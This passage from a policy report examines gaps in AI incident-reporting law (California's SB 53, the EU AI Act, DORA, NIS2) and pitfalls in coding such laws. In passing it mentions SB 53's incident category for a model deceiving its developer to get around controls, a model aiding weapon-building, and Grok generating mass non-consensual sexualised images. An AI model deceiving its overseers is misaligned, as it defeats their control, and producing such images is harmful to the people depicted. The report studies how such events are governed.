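When Hung and colleagues also included depth, finance and health care had the largest divergences. Finance's problem is mainly breadth, since only 93 of the 684 documents mention it. Of those 93, 39% give detail, which ranks finance sixth of the 14 sectors for depth.

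These scores are useful for ranking sectors but don't measure the size of a gap. Finance would have a divergence of zero on fraud only if it appeared in every document about fraud, including those about scams unrelated to banks. A sector's overall score also averages the squared differences, so too much attention raises it as much as too little. Finance's score clearly reflects too little attention, because its ratings are very high and its shares are low.

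The fraud figure needs particular caution because the appendix mixes up the definitions of fraud and weapons, so some documents labelled as being about fraud may be about weapons.

Each of the 684 documents also counts equally. A major executive order has the same weight as a section of a flood-forecasting act that sets up research fellowships and mentions AI as a possible topic.

The most serious limit is that AGORA generally leaves out laws that apply to AI without being about it. This exclusion probably matters most in finance and health care, because they are among the most heavily regulated sectors in the United States. Hung and colleagues acknowledge this limit and present their results as places to investigate further. They add that general rules may still miss some problems specific to AI, such as decisions that nobody can explain.

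### Incidents that companies need not report

Incident reporting is easier to study because a reader can check whether the law would have required anyone to report a real event. *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) sets out eight criteria for deciding when an AI incident needs an international response, drawing on fields such as public health, finance and aviation. It works through ten incidents, including a cyber-espionage campaign and a flood of sexualised deepfakes, and compares the criteria with California's SB 53 and the EU's AI Act.

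The AI Act and SB 53 mostly count an event as an incident only after harm has happened. All four of the AI Act's categories of serious incident involve harm, though breaches of fundamental rights are a partial exception. In SB 53, the only category that does not require confirmed harm is a model using deceptive techniques against its developer to get around controls.

If a duty to report incidents applies only once harm has occurred, a serious incident may go unreported because no one knows enough to recognise it. For example, a developer might see a model help someone build a weapon but not learn what the person did next, while the police might find the weapon without seeing the conversation.

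Gomez and colleagues found two routes missing from both laws. The first is for near misses, when luck or a quick response prevents serious harm. In one of their cases, security researchers took less than three minutes to get into an exposed database belonging to Moltbook, a platform for AI agents, and obtained about 1.5 million access tokens. The actual harm was small, but an attacker with the same access could have done much more. Gomez and colleagues found no binding AI framework that requires companies to report near misses. International aviation rules, by contrast, require investigators to examine them, without assigning blame.

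There is also no route for related incidents that each fall below the threshold. At the peak, xAI's Grok was producing about 6,700 non-consensual sexualised images an hour. A single image might rate as a moderate harm, but millions together are severe. SB 53 refers to "a single incident" and has no rule for adding incidents together. The AI Act mentions harm that spreads at scale but does not say how to detect a pattern.

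Some harms can't be counted as separate incidents. OpenAI estimated that about 500,000 ChatGPT users a week show signs of a possible mental health crisis. Gomez and colleagues suggest that companies monitor such figures and report unusual changes, as banks do with fraud losses. Companies would have to agree on what to count, which they have not yet done.

These findings come from reading the laws. Gomez and colleagues applied their own criteria to the ten incidents but did not apply SB 53 or the AI Act, so the test shows how well their criteria work and only illustrates what the laws might miss. The sample is also small, and other assessors might have judged some of the incidents differently.

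Schwab and colleagues found the same missing routes in their survey of twenty jurisdictions. This is weaker confirmation than it seems, because two members of Schwab's team also co-wrote the study by Gomez and colleagues, and Gomez helped design the survey's codebook.

A real case supports the criticism of California's law. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that SB 53 did not apply to a hack involving OpenAI. State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53 and a broader bill that the governor vetoed, called this a mistake.

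### What California left open

*Trust but Verify*, a November 2026 study for the Carnegie Endowment by Scott Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, also examines what SB 53 does not specify. Besides the level of detail in frameworks, they identify two choices for California: which companies the act should cover and how officials should identify urgent incident reports. They also want the state to make sure it hears enough about serious incidents and to prepare for AI that fully automates AI research.

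The California legislature knew the bill left the content of frameworks open, because a State Assembly committee told members in its analysis that the bill "does not prescribe any particular standards" for companies' disclosures. A researcher should therefore report the lack of standards as a deliberate choice.

LaRoche (2026) points out in *The Forensic Gap in AI Safety Laws* that state laws require developers to report incidents but do not specify what investigation should follow or what evidence developers must keep. A developer could report on time and still be unable to show what its model did.

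Stanford Law School's *California's "Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act" Gap Analysis* (2026) compares SB 53 with a set of AI principles and finds only "partial or vague alignment". The principles call for demonstrated capabilities and verified compliance, whereas SB 53 mostly requires companies to disclose their intentions. Almost any disclosure law would score badly against these principles. According to the analysis, the vetoed bill would have done better on several of them because it included mandatory audits and a dedicated regulator.

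The Stanford and Carnegie researchers largely agree on what the act contains but disagree about whether a disclosure law is enough for now. The Carnegie researchers see it as a first step that will give legislators evidence for later rules. They have unusual access to the people involved, but also some ties to them. Since they finished the work, one has joined the state office that receives incident reports, another has joined Anthropic, and one of their advisers has joined OpenAI.

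### Why laws are easy to misread

A company's framework is usually one document, but the law on a subject may be spread across statutes, regulations and court decisions, most of which may never mention AI. For example, the US wire fraud statute, which dates from 1952, applies to someone who uses a chatbot to swindle people online, but a search for laws on AI-enabled fraud would not find it.

Agencies often fill in a statute's details later through delegated rules. Before reporting that a statute omits something, a researcher should check whether an agency has the power to add it and has already done so. An earlier version of SB 53 let California's attorney general make rules. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, the final version instead has the Department of Technology make recommendations to the legislature. Those recommendations can fill a gap only if legislators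 act on them.

According to *What SB 53, California’s new AI law, does*, the state's Office of Emergency Services may also let companies follow a federal reporting standard in place of California's. If it does, the details of the reporting duty will be in a federal document that a search of California law would miss. The office keeps individual incident reports out of public records and publishes only anonymised yearly summaries, so outsiders will find it hard to tell how companies interpret the duty.

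A definition can narrow a reporting duty that looks broad. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) quotes part of the definition in California's SB 53, under which theft of model weights qualifies as a reportable incident only if it results in death or bodily injury. Someone coding the law could easily miss this condition and mark all theft of model weights as reportable. New York copied California's definition into the final version of its RAISE Act.

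Gomez and colleagues quote a slightly different definition from SB 53, one that also includes property damage, probably because the act defines the term twice, once for incident reports and once for whistleblowers. Researchers have to check which definition applies to the duty they are studying.

Definitions also limit whom a law protects. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reports that late amendments to SB 53 narrowed who is eligible and weakened safeguards that critics had wanted. A comparison like the one by CSIS would still count SB 53 as protecting whistleblowers.

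Courts and tribunals can apply existing rules to AI. In 2024 a tribunal in British Columbia relied on the ordinary law of negligent misrepresentation when it ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger whom its chatbot had misinformed about fares. A survey of AI statutes would have found no Canadian rule about misleading chatbots, even though ordinary law covered the passenger's claim.

Hung and colleagues point out that AGORA may lack classified documents on national security. Even so, national security appears in 415 of their 684 documents, more than any other sector. A researcher can therefore find many published documents on a subject without having seen most of the rules.

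A policy provision may not be legally binding. The federal corpus mixes bills with enacted laws, so it measures what officials have written about more than what companies must do. Most of the provisions that Schwab and colleagues found were not in binding law, and three-quarters of the binding laws and regulations did not define general-purpose AI.

One solution is to give legal force its own items on the reference list. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026), which grades countries, includes six separate questions about incident reporting, including whether an official channel exists, whether the law requires anyone to use it, whether reporting covers near misses, and whether officials have published records of handling specific incidents since 2024. A country that sets up a reporting website and then ignores it would fail the question about published records, even though it has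 an official channel.

### A gap that a banking rule fills

Suppose a bank in the European Union with two million customers uses an AI system to approve payments. The same fault blocks payments in March, April and May. Each time it affects 40,000 customers and costs €40,000.

A researcher wants to know whether the bank must treat these as one larger incident. They read the AI Act and other laws written for AI, find no rule on combining related incidents, and report a gap. Gomez and colleagues reached the same conclusion about the AI Act, so that part of the finding is correct.

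The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) covers failures of computer systems at financial firms. It applies whether or not the system uses AI, so an archive of only AI policies would normally leave it out. DORA's delegated regulation requires financial firms to add together incidents that share a root cause.

| | Each incident | All three | DORA threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customers affected | 40,000 | 120,000 | 100,000 |
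| Cost | €40,000 | €120,000 | €100,000 |

No single failure reaches either threshold, but the three together pass both. If they also meet the regulation's other conditions, the bank must report them. The reported gap does not exist for banks. A researcher who read DORA but not the delegated regulation could have missed the details.

DORA fills only part of the gap because it applies only to financial firms. An online shop with the same faulty software would have no duty under it. The AI model's developer would not have to combine reports from different customers either, though it may be the only company able to see that the same fault has affected ten banks. The researcher should report that EU financial firms must combine related incidents under a general law, and that the AI Act has no equivalent for model developers.

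Near misses are harder to classify. *From Cyber Security Incident Management to Cyber Security Crisis Management* (2025) explains that two general EU cybersecurity laws, the NIS2 Directive and the Cyber Resilience Act, let organisations report near misses voluntarily. A researcher who reads only AI laws would overlook this option. Because companies can still choose not to report, the researcher should record a voluntary channel but no duty to report.

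The same paper defends voluntary reporting. Security software produces huge numbers of alerts, most of them false alarms, and a duty to report every near miss would be very expensive and could overwhelm officials with paperwork. This is a reasonable objection to a broad duty, but a weaker objection to one that covers only the most dangerous events, such as a model helping someone with a biological weapon. Gomez and colleagues propose escalating such events immediately, before anyone has confirmed harm.
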